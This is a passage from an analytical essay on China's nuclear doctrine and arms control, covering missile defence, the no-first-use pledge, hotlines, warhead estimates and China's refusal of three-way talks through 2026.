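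Some Chinese specialists are less doubtful. Liu (2020), in *China now has the nuclear strength to hit back*, reports the view of Wang Xiangsui, a former senior colonel, that a vast network of tunnels and other defences guarantees China's security even in the worst case. Wang had no obvious interest in saying that the deterrent might fail. But his claim came ten years after Wu's last case, so both may be right about their own periods. Wu was also fairly confident about the trend. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's (2019) summary of a talk on the model, China's economic and technical capacity makes it highly unlikely that the United States could push China's deterrent below its 2010 level.

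### Missile defence as a Chinese concern

Chinese experts worried about American missile defence long before the United States had much of it. The expert writing for Brookings traces the concern to the Strategic Defense Initiative of the 1980s, President Reagan's plan for defences that included weapons in space. The concern grew in the late 1990s, when Washington began to focus on land- and sea-based interceptors. Wieninger (2025), in *China's Nuclear Rise*, notes that the Clinton administration's 1999 plan aimed to stop up to 20 missiles, about as many as China had that could reach the United States.

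A defence of that size matters much more after a first strike. Suppose it stops 20 warheads. If China launched all 250 from the earlier example, 230 would arrive. If a first strike left only 25, 5 would arrive, and if it left 20, none would. So p depends on s, and an attacker gains more from using offence and defence together than from either alone. Specialists call this combination damage limitation. The essay for Brookings similarly argues that an American first strike would destroy most of China's weapons and a small number of interceptors could deal with the rest.

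Chinese analysts saw other American deployments as part of the same plan. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2009) summarises a paper by Li and Nie that listed space-based radar and the transfer of missile submarines to the Pacific alongside missile defence. About 1,000 American submarine warheads had moved to Pacific bases, much closer to targets in China. The only verified new Chinese capability was about 20 truck-mounted long-range missiles, probably with one warhead each.

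The United States has responded that its homeland missile defences are not directed at China. The Chinese experts whom Cunningham and Fravel interviewed in 2014 accepted that the system was partly meant to protect American territory, forces and allies, but did not believe that North Korea was its only target in East Asia. They thought the radars and interceptors there went far beyond what was needed against North Korean missiles.

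Missile defences have never faced a large attack with decoys, and many specialists doubt that they would cope. Chinese analysts know this, but Wu (2015) argues that China has to plan for a future it cannot predict because the United States refuses to accept limits on missile defence. Some of the experts interviewed in 2014 worried instead that governments might believe in a system that did not work, and that this could set off a regional arms race. These concerns are reasonable for a country whose new missiles take many years to develop, though they can also justify almost any increase in the arsenal.

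The American explanation became harder to maintain in 2025, when the Trump administration announced a much larger system called Golden Dome. Guo Xiaobing, of the Institute of Contemporary International Relations, described it as the first strategic missile defence that Washington had openly aimed at rivals of similar strength.

### Why the doctrine discourages negotiated numbers

SALT and START gave the superpowers similar totals, which both wanted. A Chinese government that follows Deng's guideline instead wants to be sure that some of its warheads would arrive, and a limit on N does not guarantee that. If China accepted a ceiling of 250 warheads and improved American defences then cut p from 0.5 to 0.2, the number that arrived would fall from about 12 to 5. Without the ceiling, China could build up to 625 warheads and bring the number back to about 12.

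A ceiling on China's warheads could therefore make sense for Beijing only if it came with limits on missile defence and on the weapons and sensors that could be used to destroy Chinese missiles before launch. The ABM Treaty limited missile defence until 2002. Under the formula, negotiated cuts in the American arsenal would also help China, since a smaller attacking force would destroy fewer Chinese weapons and raise s. The doctrine gives China a reason to avoid limits on its own weapons but no reason to oppose limits on other countries' weapons, and China has generally acted accordingly.

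China also emphasises intentions, and it can learn little from a count of warheads about whether the United States would ever try to disarm or blackmail it. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reports that Chinese officials have said increasingly clearly that the two countries should stabilise their political relationship before they take up nuclear issues. Glaser and Fetter (2016) quote Chinese experts who reacted with distrust when Americans would not say whether they accepted mutual vulnerability. The experts took the refusal to mean that something was "seriously wrong in the relationship".

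American negotiators usually think limits and inspections should come first, to build trust between governments that have none. Waiting for good relations also means having no agreement in the years when one would be most useful. But a treaty limiting numbers would start with each side declaring how many weapons it had and where they were, followed by inspections. These would make China less secure immediately, in return for American promises that a later president could abandon. A no-first-use pledge requires no declarations or inspections, so China can make it, repeat it and offer it to others without revealing anything about its weapons.

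### The 2024 treaty proposal

In 2024 China proposed a treaty in which the five recognised nuclear powers would promise not to use nuclear weapons first against one another. This was a narrower version of its 1964 proposal, which covered every nuclear power and also protected countries without nuclear weapons. The United States replied that such a pledge cannot be verified.

The American reply is correct but incomplete. Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot verify what a leader will decide in the future. They could check whether a country's posture fits its promise, for instance by confirming that it stores warheads away from missiles. But this would require access to the places China most wants to hide, and China refuses inspections.

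Besides the problem of verification, Washington probably objects to a no-first-use treaty because it would constrain the United States much more than China. American strategy in the Cold War relied on the possible first use of nuclear weapons to protect European allies against larger Soviet conventional forces, and allies in Asia still depend on American nuclear protection. China has no comparable commitments and gave up first use in 1964. The treaty would therefore require the United States to change its policy, while China could keep its own. American proposals for numerical limits would instead require most of the change from China.

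### Doubts about the pledge

Americans who doubt China's no-first-use pledge question what China would do under extreme pressure, above all in a war over Taiwan. The Atlantic Council's *Adapting US strategy to account for China's transformation* (2024) argues that a crisis there could come close to threatening the survival of Xi Jinping's rule, and that under some circumstances this could lead China to use nuclear weapons first. China can easily keep the pledge in peacetime but might break it in such a war, and outsiders cannot test it beforehand.

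The growth of China's arsenal has added to suspicion of its no-first-use pledge. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, judged in *China's Nuclear Forces* (2021) that China was moving beyond a minimal deterrent. Having more weapons does not by itself contradict a promise about when to use them. But a larger and more accurate force would make a first strike less hopeless for China than it was in 1964, so the pledge now rules out an option that China might have.

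The pledge also seems deliberately ambiguous about conventional attacks on China's nuclear forces. If the United States destroyed Chinese nuclear missiles with conventional weapons, a nuclear reply would be first use in the ordinary sense. Chinese experts told Cunningham and Fravel that the government had decided how it would respond but would not say. Some thought China might retaliate with nuclear weapons if the attack had effects like those of a nuclear strike, such as spreading radiation or destroying China's ability to retaliate. One analyst saw the uncertainty as useful because it could deter a conventional attack without China formally giving up the pledge.

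In the 2014 interviews, Chinese strategists answered these doubts by saying that the stakes in any conflict with the United States would be too low for either side to risk nuclear war. They also said that, because of China's no-first-use pledge, only Washington could start a nuclear war, and that its conventional superiority meant it would have no need to. The claim about low stakes is hard to believe in the case of Taiwan. The second argument assumes that China would keep its pledge, so it will not reassure Americans who doubt that.

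China's military planning is better evidence. Cunningham and Fravel found that Chinese doctrinal texts from 1987 to 2013 describe only one nuclear campaign, a counterstrike after a nuclear attack. The Federation of American Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025* says China is thought to store nearly all its warheads separately from their launchers in peacetime, while the United States and Russia keep many of theirs on missiles and at bomber bases. A country planning a surprise first strike would want its warheads closer to their launchers.

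The evidence that China would not use nuclear weapons first is incomplete. A passage in the 1987 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a Chinese military text, suggests interest in launching missiles on warning of an attack, before the enemy's weapons land. Cunningham and Fravel count launch on warning as first use because the warning could be false. China can also move warheads to missiles in a crisis, which an American observer could read as preparation for either a first strike or retaliation.

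The ambiguity about conventional attacks could defeat its own purpose. Cunningham and Fravel warn that it may lead Americans to expect China to abandon its no-first-use pledge in a crisis, and so encourage them to build more missile defences and plan early strikes on Chinese nuclear forces. China would then need more warheads to ensure that the same number reached their targets.

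## China's objections to inspection, hotlines and risk reduction

China has refused inspection because it would expose its small nuclear force to a much stronger rival. It also distrusts hotlines. Some Chinese experts think that hotlines and rules for close encounters make it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate near China. Both objections could apply to AI, where proposals include inspecting data centres and setting up a channel for reporting incidents.

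### Intentions and capabilities

The Chinese government says it is already transparent. In *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), its State Council Information Office argued that openness about "intentions and policies" matters most at present, and that China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first is the most practical form of such openness. It pointed to ten white papers on national defence since 1995 and six reports to members of the NPT. These documents explain why China has nuclear weapons and when it would use them, but not how many it has or where they are.

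China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs warned in *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026) that "inappropriate transparency may also undermine strategic stability". It argued that nuclear powers differ in the size of their forces and the threats they face, so they cannot all disclose the same things. The Chinese delegation (2026) told the NPT review conference on 1 May that disclosure should be voluntary and equal, and should not compromise national security.

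This objection reflects an old way of protecting a small force, which is to keep an attacker uncertain about its size. China's new missile silos are a current example. Wu counts 320 of them in three fields, and Liang (2026) reports in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* that US intelligence believes a third of the silos at the new bases hold missiles. An attacker that did not know which silos were full would have to aim at all 320, which would take 640 warheads at two per silo. With an inspector's list of the full ones, it would need only about 210. Inspection would do China less harm if American intelligence can already tell the full silos from the empty ones, but Chinese planners cannot count on that.

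China wants verification for other countries. It asks the United States and Russia to make cuts that are verifiable, irreversible and legally binding. It has joined two groups of UN experts on verifying disarmament, and it says it has studied the techniques for years. But it opposes designing verification measures apart from a specific treaty, and it rejects a single template for everyone. It observed the first phase of an international partnership on verifying nuclear disarmament and has since stayed out (Kühn and Williams, 2024, *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia*). This is consistent with its demand that the largest powers make cuts first, and lets China indefinitely put off the question of inspections on its own territory.

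### The American reply

Americans respond that secrecy makes rivals plan for the worst. Cheng (2026), in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, writes that because China discloses so little, some US officials have assumed that it has abandoned its no-first-use policy and wants parity with the United States. Cheng considers both possible but not necessarily the most likely.

Such assumptions can hurt China. Wu reports that American strategists are discussing whether to deploy more warheads to target the new silos. If the United States does so, the secrecy that protected China's missiles will have helped increase the number of weapons aimed at them. Secrecy also protects less than it used to. Commercial satellite imagery revealed the silo fields.

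In *Underlying Challenges and Near-Term Opportunities for Engaging China*, Zhao (2024), a Chinese nuclear specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, doubts that China has any settled intentions to declare. He says the nuclear build-up puzzles many of China's own nuclear experts and may owe more to Xi Jinping's political instincts than to a worked-out strategy. He thinks American strategists wrongly assume a long-term plan and then imagine an aggressive one. If he is right, fuller statements of policy from Beijing would not reassure Washington much, because the policy itself might be incoherent.

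Openness about capabilities does not prevent worst-case thinking either. The United States publishes far more about its forces than China does, yet Zhao found that since at least 2020 Chinese experts had believed it was putting conventional warheads on some of its intercontinental missiles. They also thought it was arming hypersonic missiles with nuclear warheads. Both beliefs were false, and the first may have encouraged China's reported interest in conventional intercontinental missiles. Zhao thinks experts could correct such errors fairly easily from open sources. I think the better argument for disclosure is that it helps people find their mistakes, even though it will not stop them from making them.

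China was once more open than its present position suggests. The Chinese technical expert who wrote for Brookings recalls that in the early 1990s China showed American nuclear scientists around its weapons laboratory and test site. Washington had indicated that it would host Chinese scientists at the Nevada Test Site in return, but then refused. A later exchange between the two countries' weapons laboratories collapsed after a congressional accusation in 1999 that China had stolen warhead designs. Attempts to revive it under Presidents Bush and Obama failed because, by the expert's account, the American side would not acknowledge that the exchange had benefited both countries.

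This is one side's account, and Americans who believed the accusation had good reason to stop the visits. But China allowed the visits in the early 1990s, when its arsenal was much smaller and more vulnerable than it is now, so weakness alone cannot explain its secrecy. However, the visitors saw laboratories and test facilities, which would not have helped anyone find missiles, and China expected a visit in return.

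### Do hotlines reward risky conduct?

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs set out the official objection to crisis measures in its *Working Paper on Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2023), arguing that "crisis prevention should take precedence over crisis management". The ministry called it hypocritical to create crises while asking others to help reduce nuclear risks. It wanted to prevent crises by removing what it regards as their causes, so it asked nuclear powers to renounce first use, bring home nuclear weapons deployed abroad and stop building global missile defences. Most of its requests would require changes in American policy, but a few, such as lower alert levels and continued dialogue on doctrine, would apply to China as well. Kühn and Williams read the slogan about prevention as a complaint about American naval operations in the waters around China.

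*Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) describes a more specific worry, that making American patrols near China safer would encourage them, as seatbelts might encourage speeders. The ships and aircraft on these patrols accept some risk of a collision. If a hotline lets the two governments settle a collision quickly, patrols become less dangerous for Washington, which may order more of them or send them closer. A code of conduct for encounters also treats the patrols as legitimate, when China wants them to stop.

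A simple calculation shows what is at stake:

yearly risk of fighting = patrols × chance of a collision per patrol × chance that a collision escalates

China can object to hotlines without believing that they make war more likely. Suppose a hotline halves the chance that a collision escalates. If the number of patrols stays the same, the risk of fighting halves. The hotline increases the risk only if patrols more than double. If the United States responds with 50 per cent more patrols, the risk still falls by a quarter (1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75), but China has to put up with the extra patrols. An American official would probably call this a success, while a Chinese official who cares more about the patrols than about a small risk of war would call it a loss.

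China Brief's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines* describes the same worry, but neither it nor Freeman and McFarland cites evidence that American patrols increased after the two sides set up a hotline. The worry is plausible, though so far it rests only on an argument about incentives.

Much of the evidence for who holds this view is indirect. Zhao, quoted in China Brief, says Chinese leaders fear that effective hotlines "could actually embolden perceived American military provocations", especially surveillance near China's coast. Hu Bo, director of a centre for maritime strategy at Peking University, wrote in 2021 that great powers use crisis management partly to limit an adversary with little effort and keep their own forces free to act. Hu Yumin and Ma Yingjie, of the military's National Defence University, objected instead that such measures leave the deeper conflict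 between the two countries unresolved.

Wu traces China's reluctance to its tradition of building capability first and does not use the seatbelt argument. He thinks Chinese strategists are unlikely to see avoiding nuclear risks as an interest they share with Washington until they believe their weapons would survive a first strike. If he is right, China should become more willing to discuss crisis measures as its force becomes more secure, whereas the seatbelt argument implies that China should resist them for as long as American patrols continue, however many warheads it has.

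Chinese specialists are also divided. Hu Bo is sceptical about motives but wants a direct line between the two countries' regional military commanders. Ge Jun, a Chinese military officer, favours confidence-building measures with the United States, according to an article summarised by CSIS, a Washington think tank that translates Chinese texts. Wu told Chinese readers in *Arms Control and Global Strategic Stability in Great Power Competition* that regular dialogue and transparency had helped the two superpowers avoid miscalculation.

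### Unanswered calls

China has agreed to many crisis lines. It set up a presidential telephone link with the United States in April 1998, and the two defence ministries agreed on their own link in February 2008, after years of negotiation. In 2014 the two governments signed memoranda on notifying each other of major military activities and on rules for encounters at sea and in the air. They added a working group on crisis communications in 2020. Several of these agreements followed a crisis, but China has rarely used the lines during one. Most of the record below comes from Freeman and McFarland.

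| Year | Incident | What happened when Americans called |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | American aircraft bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | President Jiang Zemin refuses President Clinton's call for several days, and China suspends military contacts |
| 2001 | An American intelligence aircraft and a Chinese fighter collide | China's foreign ministry takes 12 hours to answer the US ambassador |
| 2016 | A Chinese vessel seizes an American underwater drone | The vessel acknowledges radio messages asking for its return, then ignores them |
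| 2020 | China fears an American attack before the US election | General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gets through and reassures his counterpart |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the House of Representatives, visits Taiwan | Milley and the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, cannot reach their counterparts |
| 2023 | The United States shoots down a Chinese balloon | China's defence minister refuses Austin's call |

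The 2001 collision fits the seatbelt argument best, since it arose from the kind of surveillance China wants to end. An expert quoted in the Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* says President Bush also tried 12 times to reach Jiang. The delay made the incident worse for Washington than a quick settlement would have. But if China hoped to discourage the flights, it failed. It was still protesting against "close-in reconnaissance" 25 years later, according to Anadolu's *Chinese, US militaries hold talks to 'avoid miscalculation'* (2026).

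The balloon incident fits much less well. Fortune (2023) reported that Chinese leaders saw hotlines as a way for Americans to escape the consequences of their provocations, but this time a Chinese balloon had crossed the United States. Beijing could still have regarded the shooting-down as the provocation, and its defence ministry said that Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a call. The statement sounds more like a protest than a policy of deterring American patrols.

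The Singapore school of international studies RSIS (2023) gives other reasons that could apply in both cases. Chinese leaders may think that talking about security implies accepting American operations near China, or that answering early in a crisis means giving up the initiative. RSIS also cites a 2020 Chinese military text that advises using unavoidable crises for political ends. Similarly, Wang Xue, a Nanjing University researcher quoted in China Brief, says that China refuses or delays calls to show resolve and put pressure on the other side.

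Bureaucracy explains some of the delays. Officials below the top leadership risk accusations of foreign influence if they talk to Americans without approval, so they wait for a decision, which can take days. China Brief describes a procedure in which each side gives notice, agrees to talk and schedules the call, with 48 hours allowed for a response. Bureaucracy could account for the 12-hour delay in 2001, but not for the refusal in 2023, when the ministry gave a political reason. Freeman and McFarland favour a text line that would let a junior officer acknowledge a message without replying to it, which would help with slow procedures but not with a deliberate refusal.

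The successful 2020 call is probably the most informative case. China feared an attack and wanted reassurance that none was coming, and unofficial contacts had already passed its worries to the Pentagon. China Brief concludes that when Beijing ignores a call, it sees no immediate danger of escalation. Silence is therefore less alarming than Americans often assume, provided Beijing has judged the danger correctly. But a hotline is most useful when one government has misjudged the danger without realizing it.

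China's record with its neighbours also suggests that its distrust of hotlines is not limited to those with stronger powers. Local commanders on the disputed border with India use at least six hotlines and do not have to wait 48 hours. Soldiers from both armies are close together there, so the calls protect Chinese troops too. China set up a naval hotline with Vietnam in 2024, when relations were good. But it has repeatedly ignored its hotline with the Philippines, a far weaker country, during maritime disputes, which China Brief interprets as a way of expressing displeasure.

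### Where China accepts notification and inspection

*The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* (Mokry 2025) describes China as accepting transparency and risk reduction selectively and on its own terms. The main exceptions give a fair idea of those terms, though China has not fully explained its reasons for each.

Under a 2009 agreement, China and Russia notify each other of upcoming ballistic missile and space rocket launches. These notices do not reveal how many missiles are ready for war or where they are. Russia also does not run patrols like the US ones that China objects to, so the agreement does not make safer any activity that China opposes.

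In September 2024 China notified what it called "relevant countries" before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific. It did so voluntarily, chose whom to notify and took on no duty to give notice of future launches. American warning satellites would probably have detected the launch anyway, so secrecy would have protected very little and might have caused alarm.

China accepts much more extensive inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. By its own count, international inspectors had carried out 701 inspections in China by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian factories, and no other member had received more. The convention bans chemical weapons for every member, so the inspections do not expose a deterrent that China needs to hide. It also requires Japan to pay for destroying the chemical weapons its army abandoned in China during the Second World War, which gives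 Beijing a direct interest in keeping the convention strong.

Under the CTBT, China agreed to host 11 monitoring stations and a laboratory. In April 2026, it reported that it had built all of them except one station in Beijing, for which it was still choosing a site. Six of the stations had been certified by August 2025, nearly 29 years after China signed the treaty, so China has cooperated, but slowly. The stations are part of a worldwide network that detects nuclear explosions. They could detect a test if China broke its promise to stop testing, but they would not help anyone target its missiles.

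### What China would need from the United States

None of these arrangements reveals the size or location of China's deployed nuclear force. Under each, China either has the same duties as the other members or decides for itself what to disclose. A launch-notification agreement with the United States could meet both conditions. Washington and Moscow have had one since 1988, and Kühn and Williams think one between Washington and Beijing would benefit both. But China's 2025 white paper lists only China's own agreement with Russia. What China will disclose therefore depends on its relations with the other government as well as on the information itself.

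Wu wants Washington to accept mutual vulnerability and restrain its missile defences and offensive forces. In *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?*, Rust (2025) agrees that Washington should accept mutual vulnerability and thinks China may become more open to risk reduction as it grows more confident in its own force.

Political relations improved in 2026, and military talks followed. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which relays a South China Morning Post report, says the two governments agreed in September to finish preparing a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that the crisis communication working group held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The two navies then met in Shanghai in the same week as the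 leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. But China resumed these talks without dropping its objection to American patrols, and it may well not answer the hotline after the next collision.

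## The refusal of three-way nuclear talks and the growth of China's arsenal

Since 2019 the United States has asked China to join it and Russia in three-way nuclear negotiations. China has refused every time, mainly arguing that its arsenal is far too small. China had about 320 warheads in 2020 and has nearly doubled that number since. In November 2026 it agreed to a three-way dialogue on nuclear risks, but not to any limit on weapons.

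### The invitations of 2019 and 2020

President Trump said in 2019 that he wanted an arms control agreement that would include China at some point. New START was due to expire in February 2021 unless he and President Putin extended it. In 2020, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Arms Control Working Groups Meet*, his envoy Marshall Billingslea would support an extension only if there was progress toward a new treaty that included China, covered all nuclear warheads and had strong verification.

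A treaty covering all warheads would have been harder on China than on the United States and Russia. New START counted only deployed warheads, and China kept nearly all of its warheads in storage. Inspectors could have checked the total number of Chinese warheads only by visiting the storage sites.

Fu Cong, then head of the arms control department of China's foreign ministry, said on 8 July 2020 that China "would be happy to participate the next day" in three-way talks if the United States was ready to cut its arsenal to China's level. He added that everyone knew this would not happen. CNN's *China says it won't join nuclear talks* (2020) estimated that the United States would have had to scrap more than 4,500 warheads to reach that level. In 1982 China had asked the superpowers only to halve their arsenals.

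The State Department replied as if Fu had accepted and welcomed China's "commitment to engage in arms control negotiations". A Chinese spokesman compared this to a bright person playing dumb. Fu had instead offered to discuss strategic stability and risk reduction among the five recognised nuclear powers, which would have brought in Britain and France.

Fu also thought the invitation was insincere. China Daily (2020) reported his view that Washington wanted a pretext for leaving New START so that it could seek military superiority without restrictions. There was some support for his view. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said in July that the Americans had put nothing on paper about bringing in other countries. At the end of the month Trump called China "a much lesser nuclear power" and said he would deal with Russia first, which contradicted his own envoy's condition. But the United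 States stayed in the treaty, and in 2021 the Biden administration extended it for five years without China.

The former US defence secretary Robert Gates said that China had no incentive to join three-way talks, and that a treaty giving it equal numbers would have to authorise it to build far more weapons than it had. New START allowed each party 1,550 deployed warheads, while *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that China had deployed at most 34 in January 2026. An equal limit would let China deploy about 45 times as many. A lower limit for China would make the American and Russian lead part of a treaty, which Beijing has complained about since the 1960s.

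### The silo fields and the warhead estimates

In the summer of 2021, American researchers studying commercial satellite images found three large fields of missile silos under construction in northern China. Breaking Defense (2025), citing the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reported that by January 2025 China had finished or nearly finished about 350 new silos, including some in mountains in the east.

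China does not publish the number of its missiles or warheads, and counting its silos does not show how many warheads it has. Outsiders estimate the warheads from the launchers they can see and the plutonium and uranium they think China has produced. The table combines SIPRI's estimates with a 2023 estimate from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, cited in The Straits Times' *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard*, and a 2023 Pentagon count reported by SpaceWar.

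| Date | Chinese warheads | Who made the estimate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 320 | SIPRI | CNN |
| 2023 | about 410 | *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* | The Straits Times |
| May 2023 | over 500 | Pentagon | SpaceWar |
| January 2025 | about 600 | SIPRI | Kristensen and Korda |
| January 2026 | about 620 | SIPRI | Kristensen and Korda |
| 2030 (projection) | over 1,000 | Pentagon | The Straits Times |

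SIPRI put the American stock at 5,042 nuclear warheads and the Russian stock at 5,420 in January 2026, according to UA.News' *China calls participation in disarmament talks unfair*. These totals include more than 1,000 retired warheads on each side awaiting dismantlement. Without them, Russia has perhaps 4,400. SIPRI says the two countries hold about 83 per cent of the world's 9,745 usable warheads, which implies roughly 3,700 for the United States. China has about an eighth as many warheads as the United States has in total, and about a sixth as many as the United States could use.

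The Pentagon's projection may be too high. SIPRI estimated that China added about 100 warheads a year from 2023, but only 20 in 2025. China would have to add about 95 a year to reach 1,000 by January 2030, and at 20 a year it would have 700. But one slow year is weak evidence because the estimates are rough. The two figures for 2023 differ by about 90, which is more than four times the increase reported for 2025. SIPRI expects the arsenal to keep growing over the coming decade.

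Kristensen and Korda estimate that in January 2026 China had more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia. Many were probably empty. SIPRI's press release *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) says China had loaded "hundreds" of missiles into the three northern silo fields, but the chapter by Kristensen and Korda that it publicises cites a Pentagon assessment of more than 100. The lower figure fits the intelligence estimate that about a third of the silos at the new bases were full.

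### The 2023 meeting and the 2024 suspension

American and Chinese officials held one formal meeting on arms control in these years, in Washington on 6 November 2023. It was the first in nearly five years. Sun Xiaobo, Fu's successor, met Mallory Stewart, an assistant secretary of state.

The two governments described the meeting differently. *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks* (Kuramitsu, 2023) reports that the State Department said it had stressed Chinese nuclear transparency and practical steps to reduce risks, including in space. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Hold Consultations on Arms Control and Non-proliferation* (2023) listed the NPT, cooperation among the five nuclear powers, the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, export controls and outer space. It did not mention China's build-up or any measure for reducing nuclear risks between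 the two countries.

The next day, a senior American official told Reuters that Washington had learned nothing new about China's forces or doctrine. In the Arms Control Association's *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications*, Stewart concedes there was little substantive progress but says it was unrealistic to expect any from a first meeting after so many years. Nine days after the meeting, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that the consultations should continue.

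China refused a second round of nuclear arms talks with the United States. On 17 July 2024, its foreign ministry said that American arms sales to Taiwan had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" (DW, *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales*, 2024). *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists four packages that Washington had approved since the first round, two of them in June, worth just over $1 billion in total. Congress had also appropriated $2 billion in April to help Taiwan buy weapons. The ministry said China would talk again if the United States respected its "core interests".

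*Donald Trump's Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China's Hands* (Feng, 2026) describes this as a regular Chinese tactic, in which Beijing offers talks, threatens to withdraw and collects concessions from Americans who value the talks for their own sake. As evidence that it works, Feng cites a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan that has waited for Trump's approval since January 2026.

In 2024, China tried to use nuclear talks this way but did not succeed. Washington approved the four packages while it still wanted a second meeting, and then complained that China was undermining strategic stability. China may simply have wanted to avoid more questions about its build-up, and the arms sales gave it a reason to stop the talks. The delayed package in 2026 is better evidence of leverage, though Feng links the delay mainly to Trump's wish to have Xi at a summit in Miami. Trade and the general improvement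 in relations could also explain it.

Because China puts political relations first, a dispute over Taiwan is enough reason for it to stop nuclear talks. Any dialogue on AI could end the same way, even if both governments found it useful.

### The end of New START

Putin offered in September 2025 to keep observing New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Trump turned him down, and on 5 February 2026 the last limits on the two largest nuclear arsenals lapsed. On 26 February the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said that any new agreement had to include China.

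The Chinese spokeswoman Mao Ning rejected this the next day. Sputnik's *China Rejects US Nuclear Talks Demand as Unfair & Unfeasible* (2026) reports her saying that China's nuclear forces were on "a completely different level" and that asking it to join three-way disarmament talks was unfair, irrational and impossible "at this stage". On 16 October, after Trump told an interviewer that he was discussing denuclearisation with Russia and China, she again said that joining would be unfair, unreasonable and impossible at this stage. *中国回应无核化* (2026), in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, also reports her saying that the United States had a special responsibility to disarm first.

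The phrase "at this stage" suggests that China might join later, but Mao did not say what would have to change. Fu had at least named a condition in 2020, even if he knew that Washington would never meet it.

Fu's suspicion of American motives looks more justified after 2026 than it did after the extension in 2021. The United States refused to keep limits that Russia was willing to observe, then called for a treaty with China, which had already declined. But China had built its silo fields in the meantime, so American officials had a real reason to worry about limits that bound the United States and Russia while China expanded, even if they also used the argument for other purposes.

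In February an American official accused China of carrying out nuclear explosive tests. The test ban organisation had detected two very small seismic events in China on 22 June 2020 but could not determine their cause from that data alone. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on February 25, 2026* (2026) records Mao's reply that the accusation was groundless. American and Chinese officials nevertheless met quietly on the sidelines of larger gatherings during the year to discuss the accusation.

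### The Shenzhen statement

Xi, Trump and Putin held their first three-way meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. They met for 80 minutes. The text in Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) has four points, and the first three concern UN reform, petroleum products and the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, the leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, and repeated the old formula that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought".

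The declaration contained no limits on weapons, no date for the dialogue and no specific measures for reducing risks. Daryl Kimball points out in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Association, 2026) that the declaration promised less than the statement the five recognised nuclear powers issued in January 2022. That statement included the same sentence about nuclear war but also set a world without nuclear weapons as the ultimate goal. The five have also held a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010, which Kimball says has produced no tangible results on arms control.

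Kimball is right about the content, but he does not mention the change in format. In 2020 China was willing to discuss nuclear risks only among the five powers. It has now agreed to do so with the United States and Russia alone. China therefore no longer objects to three-way talks, at least when nobody has asked it to reduce anything. This is consistent with Mao's statement in October, which ruled out talks on disarmament. According to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*, Xi also called for open channels of communication and mechanisms to prevent and manage crises.

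The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's published remarks repeated China's position that nuclear weapons should eventually be banned and destroyed, but not its demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China negotiates. The omission could signal flexibility. It could equally be a host's courtesy, since the foreign ministry had told the United States only five weeks earlier to disarm first. The omission is weak evidence of a new position until a Chinese official says that the condition has changed.

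Trump told Fox News that morning that he would love China to stop building nuclear weapons, and that the Chinese reply was, "will you reduce your nuclear weapons by 2,000 weapons?" Trump is the only source for this reply. Neither Xi's published remarks nor the joint declaration mentions such an offer, and Trump did not say who had made it or when. He told Reuters later that day that Xi agreed with the concept of limits, and he is the only source for that too.

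If China did make the offer, it was asking for much less than Fu had. A cut of 2,000 would leave the United States with about 1,700 usable warheads, still nearly three times as many as China. The terms resemble China's 1982 proposal, which makes Trump's story plausible, but he may have been describing a familiar Chinese argument as a new offer. In any case, he said that giving up half of 4,000 weapons would be very hard for him.

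### Why China is building more weapons

Most Chinese specialists, and many foreign ones, explain China's nuclear build-up by the need to survive an American attack. In Asia Times, Dan Plesch and Manuel Galileo attribute much of this need to conventional weapons. Accurate long-range missiles without nuclear warheads can now destroy hardened targets that once required nuclear weapons. The United States might use them against Chinese silos and mobile launchers, then shoot down whatever China fired back. Plesch and Galileo say that people dispute whether such an attack is realistic, but that Chinese planners take it seriously.

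China made this complaint officially in a May 2025 joint statement with Russia, reported in ECNS's *China, Russia urge nuclear-weapon states to abandon Cold War mentality* (2025). The two countries objected that Golden Dome ignores the link between offensive and defensive weapons, and criticized American work on destroying missiles before launch. Researchers had found China's silo fields four years earlier, so Golden Dome cannot have caused their construction, but it gives China a reason to keep building.

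Silos are useful to a country worried about surviving an attack partly because of their number, even though they cannot move and satellites can see them. An attacker would need 640 warheads to cover all the northern silos, about 41 per cent of the number New START allowed the United States to deploy. Silos also let a country launch quickly if it has warning of an attack. Kristensen and Korda say that China is developing an early-warning system, and that deploying a few warheads alongside it would seem intended to strengthen China's ability to retaliate.

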